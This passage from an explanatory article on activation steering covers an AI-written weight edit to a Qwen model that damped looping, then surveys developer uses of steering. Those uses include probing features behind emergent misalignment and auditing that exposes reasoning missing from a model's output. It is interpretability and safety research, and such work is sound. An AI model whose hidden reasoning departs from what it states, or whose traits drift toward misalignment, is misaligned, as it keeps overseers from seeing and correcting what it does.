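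Understanding can also improve a change found by other means. In 2026 researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small Qwen model better at mathematics. Astra wrote a program that changed some of the model's weights without any training, and the model's mathematics improved markedly. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) worked out what the edit did. The small model often got stuck in loops, and Astra had compared short texts with and without repetition to find a direction in its activations that corresponded to looping. The new weights pushed the activations along this fixed direction, by an amount that depended on the activations. The edit was the same kind of steering as the rank-one weight changes described earlier.

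Knowing this, Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but trained a second vector to set how strongly to apply it at each moment, which improved the model further. Their explanation also showed that Astra's choice of examples had mattered, because finding the direction from short artificial examples worked substantially better than finding it from the model's real attempts at mathematics problems. Understanding the model led directly to the second improvement, though it had not been needed for the first.

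### What developers have used steering for

AI developers have mostly described using steering for research and for checking models. Golden Gate Claude was a brief public demonstration. OpenAI strengthened and weakened features in GPT-4o to find which ones caused emergent misalignment. Anthropic, in experiments with persona vectors, steered models during training to keep unwanted traits from developing. Goodfire's Auto Steer is closer to a tool for controlling what a model writes, but it reduced the model's performance, as described earlier.

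Anthropic's researchers have also applied the Jacobian lens to auditing, the search for unwanted behaviour that ordinary testing might miss. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that reading and changing these representations can uncover reasoning that does not appear in a model's output. This is close to what Olah asked for in the 2021 prompt. Auditing has different requirements from controlling style, because an auditor can learn from an intervention even when it makes the text worse, which would defeat the purpose for someone who wants a better letter.

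Even when reading a model's activations reveals a problem with its writing, correcting the training data may fix it better than steering. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian because of faulty training examples.
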